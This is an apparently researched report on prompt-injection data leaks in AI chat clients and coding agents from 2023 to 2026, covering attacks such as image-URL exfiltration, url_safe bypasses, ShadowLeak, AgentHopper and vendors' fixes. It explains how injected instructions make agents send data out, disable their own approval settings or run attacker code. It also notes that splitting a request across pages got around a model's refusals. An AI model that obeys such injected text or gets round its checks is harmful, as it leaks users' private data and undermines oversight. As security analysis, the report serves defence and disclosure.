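Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found it independently a few days later, as SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* confirms.

Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes an attack that relied on users copying text carelessly. When a user copied text from the attacker's website, a script on the site added an instruction to it, and the user then pasted both into ChatGPT. The instruction could also make ChatGPT attach an invisible image to each later answer, so that the user's next questions leaked too. On 14 April, Willison (2023) drew attention to the attack in a post with the same title.

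Samoilenko reported that the same text didn't work every time. The attack could easily leak the user's previous message or a piece of code, but leaking passwords or keys was very difficult. He advised OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images at all.

Rehberger's version worked without the user pasting anything. ChatGPT was gaining plugins that could fetch web pages and video transcripts, and an instruction in the fetched text could take over the conversation. He reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April. According to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI replied that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Some months later, in *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he warned that waiting would make the problem harder to fix, because more and more plugins relied on ChatGPT to display images from anywhere.

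### The first repairs

Rehberger reported each of the flaws in the table below, and the dates come mainly from his blog.

| Client | Reported | Repaired | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat (now Copilot) | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 days | Images load only from a few Microsoft servers |
| ChatGPT on the web | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, in part | About 8 months | The client checks each image's address with OpenAI first |
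| ChatGPT for macOS | 9 April 2023 (the general flaw) | September 2024 | About 17 months | The same check reaches the desktop application |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 days | Images load only after a click |
| Google Bard (now Gemini) | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | At most 30 days | Apparently, a filter on data in image addresses |
| ChatGPT, ways around the check | October 2024 | About August 2025 | About 10 months | A stricter check |

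The date of Microsoft's fix is uncertain. In Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* (2023), Rehberger gives 15 June, the day Microsoft notified him. In 2026 he put the fix in May. Both dates could be right if Microsoft notified him some weeks after the fix.

Microsoft's fix used a content security policy, which is an allow-list that a website sends with its pages, naming the servers from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser blocks everything else, and no wording in the attacker's text can change the list. Microsoft's list for Bing Chat contained four of its own Bing servers, and Rehberger's earlier attacks stopped working.

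Anthropic made a smaller change, replacing Claude's automatic display of images with a "Show Image" button, as Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. He considered this imperfect because a user might still click the button, but it stopped data from leaking automatically.

Google's Bard had a content security policy when Rehberger tested it, but the policy did not stop him from extracting a conversation. It trusted every server under Google's main domain, where anyone can run small programs called Apps Scripts. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger wrote a script that copied any data included in its web address into a document he could read. He then had Bard read a Google document containing hidden instructions, which made it load an image from the script's address with the conversation added. As with GitHub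 in the case Willison cited, the attack used an approved site to collect stolen data. After Google's repair, the policy was unchanged and images still appeared, so Rehberger inferred that Google had started to filter out addresses with inserted data.

### OpenAI's url_safe check and its gaps

OpenAI introduced its first safeguard in December 2023. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, and displayed the image only if the service classified the address as safe. When Rehberger tried his usual attack, the service rejected the address.

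OpenAI did not publish the rules behind these verdicts. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger describes testing 36 images on his own server, one for each letter and digit. Their addresses were almost identical, but only nine passed the check. He could still leak the word "hi" by having ChatGPT request the right images in turn. Rehberger called the check a step in the right direction. Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, thought it "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside servers.

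The client called url_safe, so OpenAI had to add the check to each of its applications separately. The iPhone application did not have it in December 2023, and the macOS application did not get it until September 2024.

By then the flaw could do more harm because ChatGPT had a memory, which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger showed that an attacker could use the macOS application to save an injected instruction in this memory. ChatGPT then leaked everything the user typed and every answer, including in new conversations. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reported that OpenAI had patched the application. People who used only the website already had some protection nine months earlier.

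Even where the check ran, it approved some addresses that attackers could use. In October 2024 Rehberger reported several bypasses to OpenAI. One used Microsoft's cloud storage, which the check approved even though anyone can rent space there and read a log of incoming requests. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* recounts how he found in 2025 that some of these bypasses still worked. He used the Microsoft one to extract a user's recent chat history, with an instruction that could be placed in a web page or a PDF. He had asked OpenAI about the fix several times during the preceding month and received no update, so he published the finding but withheld the text of the attack.

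The security company Tenable (2025) found a similar hole. The check always approved addresses at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, but the links in Bing's search results are Bing addresses that redirect to the listed sites. An attacker whose site appeared in Bing therefore had an approved address that led to his server. This was one of seven flaws and techniques that Tenable disclosed in November 2025, and OpenAI had fixed only some of them by then, according to The Hacker News (2025).

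Rehberger dates the stricter version of url_safe to around August 2025, about 28 months after his first report. He writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that it stopped the attacks he had presented in 2024 and 2025.

A check on images in the client also does not block requests sent from OpenAI's own servers. In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can analyse a user's email. TechRadar's *ChatGPT hit by a zero-click, server-side vulnerability* describes how an email with hidden instructions made the agent send data out from OpenAI's servers, leaving almost no evidence for the victim's employer to find.

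OpenAI blocked that attack, but Radware soon revived it under the name ZombieAgent. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 news story, reports that the new version gave the agent a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, so that it could send out the data one character per request. Rehberger had used much the same method with images in 2023. OpenAI responded by further restricting which links from emails ChatGPT would open.

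### Only addresses that already exist

Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell of OpenAI explained the company's current rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026). OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to automatically open a page or load an image, ordinary software looks for the exact address in the crawler's records.

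If the address is in the records, ChatGPT loads it. If not, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from her conversation. An address the model has just composed from her private data will almost certainly be missing from the records, because it didn't exist until then. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the chat.

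Spânu and Shadwell prefer this to a list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, the weakness Tenable exploited through Bing. A short list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

A manipulated model can't put data into a new address, but it can still leak some information by choosing among addresses that the crawler already knows, because the choice can carry information to whoever controls those pages. Rehberger described this possibility in 2023 and writes that OpenAI acknowledges it in the technical paper accompanying the post.

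The amount of data that can leak this way depends on the number of addresses and requests. If an attacker has n suitable addresses and the model makes k requests that arrive in order, there are n^k possible sequences. For example, 32 addresses and four requests give 1,048,576 sequences, which is enough to encode any six-digit security code. Leaking a long conversation would take thousands of requests, whereas in 2023 a single image address could carry a summary of it. The new rule therefore protects long texts much better than short secrets.

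Rehberger suggests that ChatGPT should visit each address only once per session. In the example, this would barely hinder an attacker stealing a six-digit code, who would need five requests instead of four. But an attacker with 32 addresses could send at most about 25 letters per session. The limit would be much higher for an attacker with thousands of indexed pages. In the link-preview test in *Silent Egress*, splitting data across requests reduced the measured rate of leaks by 73%.

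OpenAI claims only that the rule stops an agent from quietly leaking data through an address. The rule doesn't ensure that the page at that address is trustworthy. In May 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT still automatically loading images from pages it had summarised and showing those pages' links as clickable links in its reply. An attacker could use this for phishing, luring the user to a fraudulent site. The finding doesn't show that the address rule had failed, because an address already on a public page need not contain anything private.

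### Which addresses Claude may open

Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a rule in the web fetch tool that Anthropic offered to developers in September 2025. Claude could open an address only if it had already appeared in a user's message, in the results of certain tools, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch.

Willison approved of the ban on composed addresses but warned that many developers paste untrusted text into what the software counts as the user's message, which makes any address in that text acceptable. Developers could also restrict the tool to a list of named sites. He considered this much stronger, provided that none of the sites could pass data on, but thought that was tricky to guarantee.

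The loophole that Willison reported in July 2026 was in the ordinary Claude chat application, which could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul, who found the loophole, built a site that posed as a directory in which Claude had to look up its user one letter at a time. Each page linked to pages for the possible next letters, and by following these links Claude spelled out personal details from its memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the directory only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing odd.

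Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid Paul no reward. Ten months before, Anthropic had listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source in its documentation and warned of residual risk, so the attack used something the designers had deliberately allowed.

Since Anthropic closed the loophole, Claude can open only addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. The drawback is that Claude can no longer follow links on the pages it reads. A manipulated Claude can presumably still leak a little information through its choice of which search results to open. The attacker would first have to get several of their own pages into those results, which is harder than writing links on a page they control.

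### Did old flaws return in Copilot and Gemini?

The same kind of leak returned at Microsoft, though in different products from the Bing Chat of 2023. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* summarises SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. The attacker first put an instruction in a link to Copilot's search page. Copilot then searched the user's data and wrote an image address containing the results.

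Microsoft had software that would have made the image harmless, but Copilot's answer appeared on screen piece by piece, and the browser requested the image before the software had processed the complete answer. The content security policy didn't block the request because it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. The policy that protected Bing Chat in 2023 also allowed requests to Bing's main site, although that doesn't prove that the same attack would have worked then.

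Two other attacks on Copilot defeated different safeguards. In EchoLeak, reported in 2025, Aim Labs used an alternative Markdown notation that Microsoft's link filter didn't recognise, and sent the data through a link-preview service in Microsoft Teams. Reprompt targeted the personal version of Copilot, where a check against leaks applied only to the first web request, so Varonis had Copilot make the request twice. Microsoft's newer Copilot Cowork agent was also vulnerable to image leaks. It could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval, and according to Willison, images in such a message could leak data when the user opened it.

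Another report on Copilot is weaker evidence that the flaw had returned. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, shows Copilot Chat leaking a secret key from a programmer's working environment through an image request. Microsoft closed the case without a fix on 4 November 2025, saying that the attack required several unusual steps by the user, did not work reliably in other environments, and went past warnings meant to reduce the risk. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible in that environment, but provides little evidence about the risk to people who use Copilot as an ordinary chat client.

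Gemini's record looks better on images. Google told users that Gemini removes images from outside addresses, and Checkmarx accepted that this prevents the zero-click leak, so the evidence doesn't point to a return of the 2023 image flaw. An attacker can still have Gemini write a link that contains private data, which leaks if the user clicks it. Google removes links to sites already known to be malicious, but this doesn't catch newly registered sites. Checkmarx reported the one-click leak on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later, saying that a fix was infeasible.

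### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest safeguard, Lockdown Mode, is off by default. It came to ChatGPT's plans for large organisations, schools and healthcare on 13 February 2026 and began to reach personal accounts on 4 June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode removes the features that an attacker might use to send data out, rather than trying to detect attacks.

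With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no request to an outside site. Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images from the web. Code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services where that access would conflict with its protections.

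OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes limits to the mode's protection. In organisations, administrators still decide which connected applications people can use. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, keeps whatever network access it had, and users can switch the mode off for a single conversation. Hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still reach the model and produce a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak.

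OpenAI describes the mode as meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and as unnecessary for most users. It protects only people who choose it or whose employer does. OpenAI writes that the mode disables some features entirely because the company can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them. Those features are on by default in ordinary ChatGPT, where users depend on the address rule, sandboxes, monitoring and the model's training. These protections may be enough for most people, but they offer a weaker guarantee than disabling the features.

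Researchers at Check Point, a security company, then found a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. They published the flaw on 5 November 2026, after OpenAI had fixed it on 18 September. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written. A sandbox around the preview is supposed to stop the page from contacting the outside world without the user's consent, but it allowed pop-up windows. OpenAI had blocked the function normally used to open them. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), a second frame inside the preview still had a working version of the function, and the window it opened was outside the sandbox and free of Lockdown Mode's limits.

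The attack could begin with a custom version of ChatGPT that the attacker had made and shared. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the theft worked without a click only in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, because its built-in browser opened pop-up windows without waiting for the user. OpenAI removed the two sandbox permissions responsible, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. The fix was on OpenAI's servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, so users didn't have to install an update, unlike in 2024, when macOS users did.

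This was an ordinary web programming mistake, and a better-trained model would not have fixed it. A deterministic control fails when its developers overlook a route. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another overlooked route, found earlier, in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but it could look up website names, and an attacker could hide data in those names. TechRadar's *A hard truth for the AI era* reported that OpenAI fixed this on 20 February 2026.

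### How far four vendors' histories can be trusted

Chat clients have become better at stopping stolen data from leaving. The original attack, which sent out a summary of the conversation in a single image request, no longer works in the form that Rehberger reported to any of the four companies. Users got most of this protection by default. To steal data from ChatGPT through a URL, an attacker now has to prepare pages in advance and extract the data in small pieces, or find a new flaw in the application.

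*The Framing Gap* (August 2026) gives some independent evidence that the whole product's safeguards help. Injected instructions led a model to leak a secret in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through OpenAI's API, but none of the 48 valid trials in ChatGPT produced a leak. The researchers could not see inside the product and did not attribute the difference to any one safeguard. The sample is also small, so even if the true leak rate were 6%, 48 trials would show no leaks about one time in twenty.

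The repair times are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic took 14 days and OpenAI eight months, but their circumstances differed. Anthropic received its report in July 2023, when the flaw was already public, while OpenAI had no bug bounty programme when Rehberger first wrote to it. The companies also chose different repairs, and Claude's button was presumably quicker to build than a service that checks every address. Most of the early history comes from one researcher, who decided which products to test and how often. He tested ChatGPT repeatedly, which partly explains its long list of failures. A client with fewer reported failures may be safer or may have been tested less.

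The record also contains only published flaws, so it can't show how many people lost data through them or how many other routes remain open. A fix in a company's main product may not reach its other products. PromptArmor, a security company, found the old image flaw in the page where developers review the logs of applications built on OpenAI's models. A developer who blocked images in an application could still leak its users' data by opening the log. Rehberger expects more cases like this, because not every developer at OpenAI will know that the safeguard exists.

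## Vulnerability reports across other products, and how vendors answered

By the end of 2023, anyone building an AI product could read how the image leak worked and how Microsoft and Anthropic had stopped it. Later reports on other products show how many developers used that knowledge. Many of these reports are about coding agents, which can do more damage than a chat client because they run commands on machines that may hold passwords and unpublished code.

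### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published 29 posts in his Month of AI Bugs series. The posts, all listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, cover 15 named products. By main subject, 12 are about stealing data, eight about making an agent run an attacker's commands, and four about instructions that people can't see on screen. Two show agents opening a machine to the internet. The other three cover a faulty check on file access, missing controls on connected tools, and an experimental virus.

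Rehberger wrote in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace the Red, 2025), the post announcing the series, that every coding agent he had reviewed had flaws. His closing list doesn't include a count of fixes, but his and Willison's accounts of individual flaws show that vendors had fixed the flaws in at least nine of the posts by December 2025. For at least eight posts, no vendor had confirmed a fix when Rehberger published.

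Some fixes were quick. Claude Code asked the programmer for permission before running most commands but ran a few without asking, including some that look up a website's address. An injected instruction could make it look up a website name with a stolen key hidden in it, much as in Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, and whoever ran the server answering for that name could read the key. In the conference talk *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) says that he reported this flaw on 26 May 2025 and that Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, 11 days later. Amazon fixed the same flaw in Amazon Q Developer. The company took 12 days to fix another flaw in that product, which let an attacker run any code.

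Rehberger also noticed that Claude sometimes refused to send data to domains known for security testing, but always complied when he used an unrelated domain of his own. A tester who tried only the well-known domains would have overestimated the model's resistance.

Other vendors stopped replying or never replied. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, acknowledged Rehberger's reports of 6 April 2025 within days, but still hadn't answered his questions about a fix when he published *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* on Embrace the Red more than 120 days later. Windsurf, another coding agent, acknowledged his reports of 30 May and then stopped replying, according to Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, reported a different attack to Windsurf on 1 August, followed up two weeks later, and published on 17 October without having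 had a reply. Its attack stole a key from a project even with automatic execution switched off. Since Windsurf failed to respond to two unconnected reporters, Rehberger's way of reporting is unlikely to be the reason. An update to Embrace the Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* adds that contact resumed after the series had begun.

The experimental virus, AgentHopper, shows how such flaws could be combined. Rehberger wrote one text with a separate instruction for each of four agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and AWS Kiro. When a programmer asked one of these agents to examine infected code, the agent would run a program that copied the text into the programmer's other projects, and colleagues would then download it. Rehberger added an approval step so that the virus couldn't spread by accident. AgentHopper relied on flaws in real products, whereas the email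 worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 ran in a mock application.

### Old flaws in new products

The image leak is the best test of whether vendors applied lessons from other products, because the remedy was public and fairly simple. GitHub fixed the leak in Copilot Chat in June 2024 by blocking images from untrusted sites. Willison, in *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, listed five earlier products with the same flaw. Fourteen months after GitHub's fix, Rehberger found the flaw in Cline, a coding agent with over two million downloads, where it could leak passwords and keys stored on the user's computer. Embrace the Red's *Cline* notes that the flaw resembles one Microsoft had already fixed.

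Like Cline, Devin, Windsurf and Amp displayed images from any source. So did OpenHands, an open-source agent, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*. Amp's developers fixed the leak. Another researcher found the same leak in the AI chat of Theia, a programming tool from Eclipse, and Theia's developers also published a fix. The security company VerSprite complains in *Another Day, Another Leak* that the maker of CodeGPT, a programming extension, took no action on a data leak.

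Even within one company, lessons from one product didn't reliably reach others. Google fixed an image leak in Bard in October 2023. In 2024 Rehberger found image leaks in Google's document assistant, NotebookLM, and its developer tool, AI Studio, and in May 2025 he found one in its coding agent, Jules. In June 2025 the security company Noma reported an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, which it named GeminiJack. In November another researcher reported one in Antigravity, Google's new programming application.

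Coding agents also brought a new class of flaw, which likewise soon appeared in several products. GitHub Copilot could change files in a project without asking the programmer, including the file that held its own settings. An injected instruction could make it turn off requests for approval and then run whatever the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed this on 12 August 2025. Amp and AWS Kiro had much the same weakness, and OX Security reported it in Windsurf in April 2026. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*, a vendor's summary, describes how displaying an attacker's web content made Windsurf add a hostile tool to its settings, with no click or approval.

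Fixing each agent separately may not be enough. Rehberger showed in September 2025 that Copilot and Claude Code, running on the same computer, could change each other's settings, so an attacker who controlled one could use it to remove the other's restrictions. He writes in Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* that such flaws are hard to get fixed because each vendor typically cares only about its own agent.

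One old flaw became worse as models improved. Certain special characters are invisible on screen, but a model can read them as letters, so an attacker can hide an instruction in text that looks harmless. Rehberger told Google on 22 February 2024 that its Gemini models could follow such instructions, and Google accepted the report as valid. Models at the time weren't very good at following them, but Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, often did, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*. Jules, which runs on Gemini, had the same weakness and still had it when it left its trial phase. The developers of Amp and Amazon Q had protected their users by handling the characters in their own software, but in December 2025 Rehberger said that Google had still not dealt with them in the model or in the service developers use to access it.

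### Seven cases from 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have also found the problem outside coding agents and beyond what Rehberger chose to test. Willison describes five of the seven cases in the table. The dates are when each case became public.

| Product | Date | Where the attacker's text enters | How data leaves, or what the agent does | Vendor's answer, with time to fix if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
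| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711) | June 2025 | An email | An image request, passed on by a preview service in Teams | Fixed |
| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | September 2025 | A web form for sales enquiries | An image request to an approved domain that had expired | Fixed, with a new list of trusted addresses |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | A web page posing as a technical guide | A visit to an approved site that logs requests | "Known issue"; a fix in progress |
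| Superhuman, an email application | January 2026 | An email | An image request that submits a Google form | Treated as high priority and fixed |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Content the agent reads | An upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Unclear |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | May 2026 | Content the agent reads | Images in a message to the user's own inbox | Unclear |
| Microsoft Copilot for Word | July 2026 | A document | The instructions copy themselves | No full mitigation after 144 days |

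All of the first six cases end in data theft, and four of them use an image request to send the data out. The Word case is a different kind of attack because its instructions copy themselves and can reach people the attacker never contacted.

### Why the data could get out

Some products did not restrict where the agent could connect. Devin had a browser, a command line and a chat window that displayed images, and Rehberger could leak secrets through each of them. Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* advises Cognition to block internet access by default and let users make exceptions. Devin also had a tool that could make a program on its machine reachable from the internet. In Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, an injected instruction got the agent to start a web server that offered its files and then publish the server's address. The main obstacle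 was the model's refusals, which Rehberger could get around by rephrasing. The model often refused when a single page asked for all of this, but complied consistently when he split the request between two pages.

More careful vendors restricted outgoing traffic but approved a site that could receive stolen data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets programs contact only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's service for developers, where any customer can store files. PromptArmor wrote an injected instruction that contained the key to an attacker's account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The restriction allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain. Allowing uploads only with the user's own key would presumably have stopped the theft.

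Superhuman made a similar mistake by allowing images from Google's document site, which also hosts forms that save whatever a URL contains. Salesforce's list of approved domains still included one whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could put hidden instructions into a sales enquiry form, and when an employee later asked Agentforce about that enquiry, the agent added customers' email addresses to an image's URL. Noma's researchers registered the lapsed domain and received the data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and then added a separate control on the links its agent may write.

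Rehberger's attack on Bard had shown the danger of approved sites in 2023. In August 2025, Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, warned again about approving broad domains where strangers can rent a server, after OpenAI's Codex had suggested one. Three months later, Antigravity's default list of approved sites included a public service built to record incoming requests. Antigravity's developers may have included it because programmers use it to test software.

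A new feature can also open a route that existing restrictions don't cover. The image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork used messages to the user's own inbox, which seem harmless because they go to nobody else. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, can create download links that work without a password, and an attacker could get such a link through the image request. The link is short but gives access to the entire file, so limiting how much text can be sent out in a web address would not have helped much.

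OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, had a comparable gap in February 2025. It usually asked for confirmation before submitting a form. Rehberger built a page with no submit button that sent him text as the agent typed it. Operator typed in a private email address from the user's account on another site. OpenAI fixed the weakness within weeks, though Rehberger couldn't tell how.

Windsurf gained a memory like ChatGPT's, and Embrace the Red's *Windsurf* describes an injection that used this memory to keep leaking data. Rehberger had done the same with ChatGPT a year earlier. In July 2026 Manifold Security found a more ordinary mistake in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another browser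 extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's mail and documents, silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

### Fixed, known or intended

Willison noticed that the flaws still open after Rehberger's deadlines, usually 90 or 120 days, were mostly ones whose repair would have made the product much less useful. Removing a domain from a list hardly affects users, but stopping a coding agent from running commands or visiting new websites takes away much of its usefulness. This explains much of the difference between vendors' answers, but not all of it, since Cline and OpenHands could have blocked outside images without losing much.

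Vendors use several labels for flaws they decline to fix. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that a support ticket could make the coding agent Cursor steal a secret key. The ticket reached Cursor through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools and data. Cursor's makers called this a "known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Support tickets come from customers, so a company that followed this advice would have to disconnect its ticket system from Cursor.

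Google also used the words "known issues" for Antigravity. Its page for bug hunters listed two attacks through prompt injection, stealing data and running malicious code, which made reports of them ineligible for a reward. Google said it was working on fixes, but it told the researcher who reported Antigravity's image leak that the behaviour was intended. OpenAI had told Rehberger much the same about ChatGPT's images in April 2023 and later built a check for them.

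A vendor may also close a report because the product carries a warning. In October 2024, Rehberger showed that a web page could make Claude's computer-use demonstration download and run a malicious program. Anthropic closed his report as informative, saying its disclaimer already described the risk. That December, after weeks of questions and answers, xAI closed all his reports on its Grok assistant as "Informational". A disclaimer is a reasonable answer for an experimental tool aimed at developers, but a much weaker one for a product that millions of people use for their email, since few of them will have read it.

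These labels can change. Rehberger later reported that Claude could send a user's files to an attacker, by what appears to be the same route that PromptArmor used against Cowork. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first classed this as a "model safety issue" instead of a security vulnerability, and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it did anything unexpected. Anthropic then confirmed that its reporting programme covered such leaks. Even so, it later released Cowork with the route open.

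Within one year, Google paid for reports of prompt injection in its main assistant but refused to pay for comparable reports on another product. Tenable (2025) reported a leak of Gemini's saved information on 4 April 2025, and Google paid a reward six days later and then withdrew the vulnerable model. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a second leak, which Google rewarded after 57 days and has since fixed.

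### The normalization of deviance

Rehberger explains such decisions more critically, borrowing the idea of "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The idea is that an organisation departs from its safety rules, nothing goes wrong, and the departure becomes normal practice.

Rehberger thinks AI vendors are going the same way, according to Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and in his longer notes. In Rehberger's view, vendors let the output of unreliable models trigger consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, they become less careful or drop human oversight, and they come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Rehberger's conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), adds that they shift responsibility to users at the same time.

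The vendors' own answers support part of this. Cursor left users to judge which sources were safe, and Anthropic at first asked its users to watch for theft as it happened. Google listed the running of hostile code as a known issue when it released Antigravity. When he announced his series, Rehberger complained that vendors who seemed unsure how to handle prompt injection were still adding riskier capabilities.

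Vendors now pay rewards for at least some prompt injection reports and publish advisories, practices that hardly existed for these flaws in early 2023. OpenAI has also published the rule that decides which addresses ChatGPT may open, so outsiders can look for flaws in its design. That rule and Salesforce's new control each block a whole class of leaks. In August 2026, researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed that an attacker could use a single hostile bug report on GitHub to take over automated coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), although customers with similar default settings could still be at risk.

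It's harder to show that fixes are getting faster. Anthropic took 11 days to fix a flaw in Claude Code in 2025, and 14 days to fix one involving Claude's images in 2023. According to SC Media, Noma reported GeminiJack in June 2025 and Google resolved it by November. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the personal version of Copilot that researchers reported in December 2025. The Hacker News dates the patches to 18 August 2026 and says the researchers found no sign of real attacks. OpenAI's first partial fix for ChatGPT's image leak in 2023 also took about eight months. These flaws differ in difficulty, so a handful of intervals can't establish a trend in either direction.

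Vaughan's idea concerns standards that decline inside an organisation, and the record supports it only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic both became stricter about leaks they had at first declined to treat as vulnerabilities. Many of the worst cases come from younger products whose developers seem never to have adopted the older safeguards, which looks more like inexperience or haste than declining standards. Google fits Rehberger's account better, since it fixed the image leak in Bard in 2023 but two years later called the one in Antigravity intended behaviour. Rehberger's argument is strongest when applied to the decision to release agents with known weaknesses that have no good remedy. A vendor could defend that decision by pointing to the benefits and how little harm is known, but this defence weakens as attackers take an interest in agents, and attackers did later compromise Cline.

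### Reports without a denominator

A vulnerability report shows that an attack worked on a particular version of a product under the conditions the researcher describes. It doesn't show what share of products are vulnerable, because researchers seldom list the products they attacked without success. Rehberger's 2025 finding of flaws in every coding agent he reviewed comes closest to a rate. The result is striking, but he chose the agents himself, and finding at least one flaw in each doesn't show how hard the flaws were to find or whether later versions have fewer.

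The number of reports can also rise while products improve. If researchers tested ten products one year and found a leak in eight, then tested 100 three years later and found a leak in 40, reports would have increased fivefold even though the share of leaky products had halved. Since 2023, the numbers of AI products and of people testing them have both grown, and the testers have better tools. Rehberger says in the description of his December talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, that he used AI to find some of the 2025 flaws quickly.

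The same difficulty arises with software in general. In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI examined a sharp rise in serious entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of software flaws. It attributed part of the rise to flaws becoming easier to find, but thought greater interest in looking for them might also have contributed. Later corrections to the catalogue had raised the previous monthly record from about 440 serious flaws to about 490.

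Statistics that cover only AI flaws have further problems. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Trend Micro, which sells security products, counts 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025, including 1,593 of high or critical severity. Those 1,593 are 48.9% of the flaws that had a severity score but only 26.2% of the total, because nearly half had no score. The total also covers all kinds of AI software, so it can't be used as a count of prompt injections.

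Many flaws never enter such a catalogue. Amazon issued an advisory for the code-execution flaw in Amazon Q almost three months after fixing it, and never assigned it a CVE number. Rehberger says some vendors patch flaws without announcing them. A vendor that publishes every flaw will therefore look less secure than one that hides them.

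## Tests of how well models resist injected instructions

Laboratory tests can measure the share of attacks that succeed, which vulnerability reports cannot, because the testers know how many attacks they tried. Most published results appear in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies issue with new models, and these results are the best evidence that defences have improved. In most tests that a company repeated from one model to the next, the newer model followed injected instructions less often, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. But the companies ran most of these tests themselves, and the results depend heavily on who or what carried out the attacks.

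### OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

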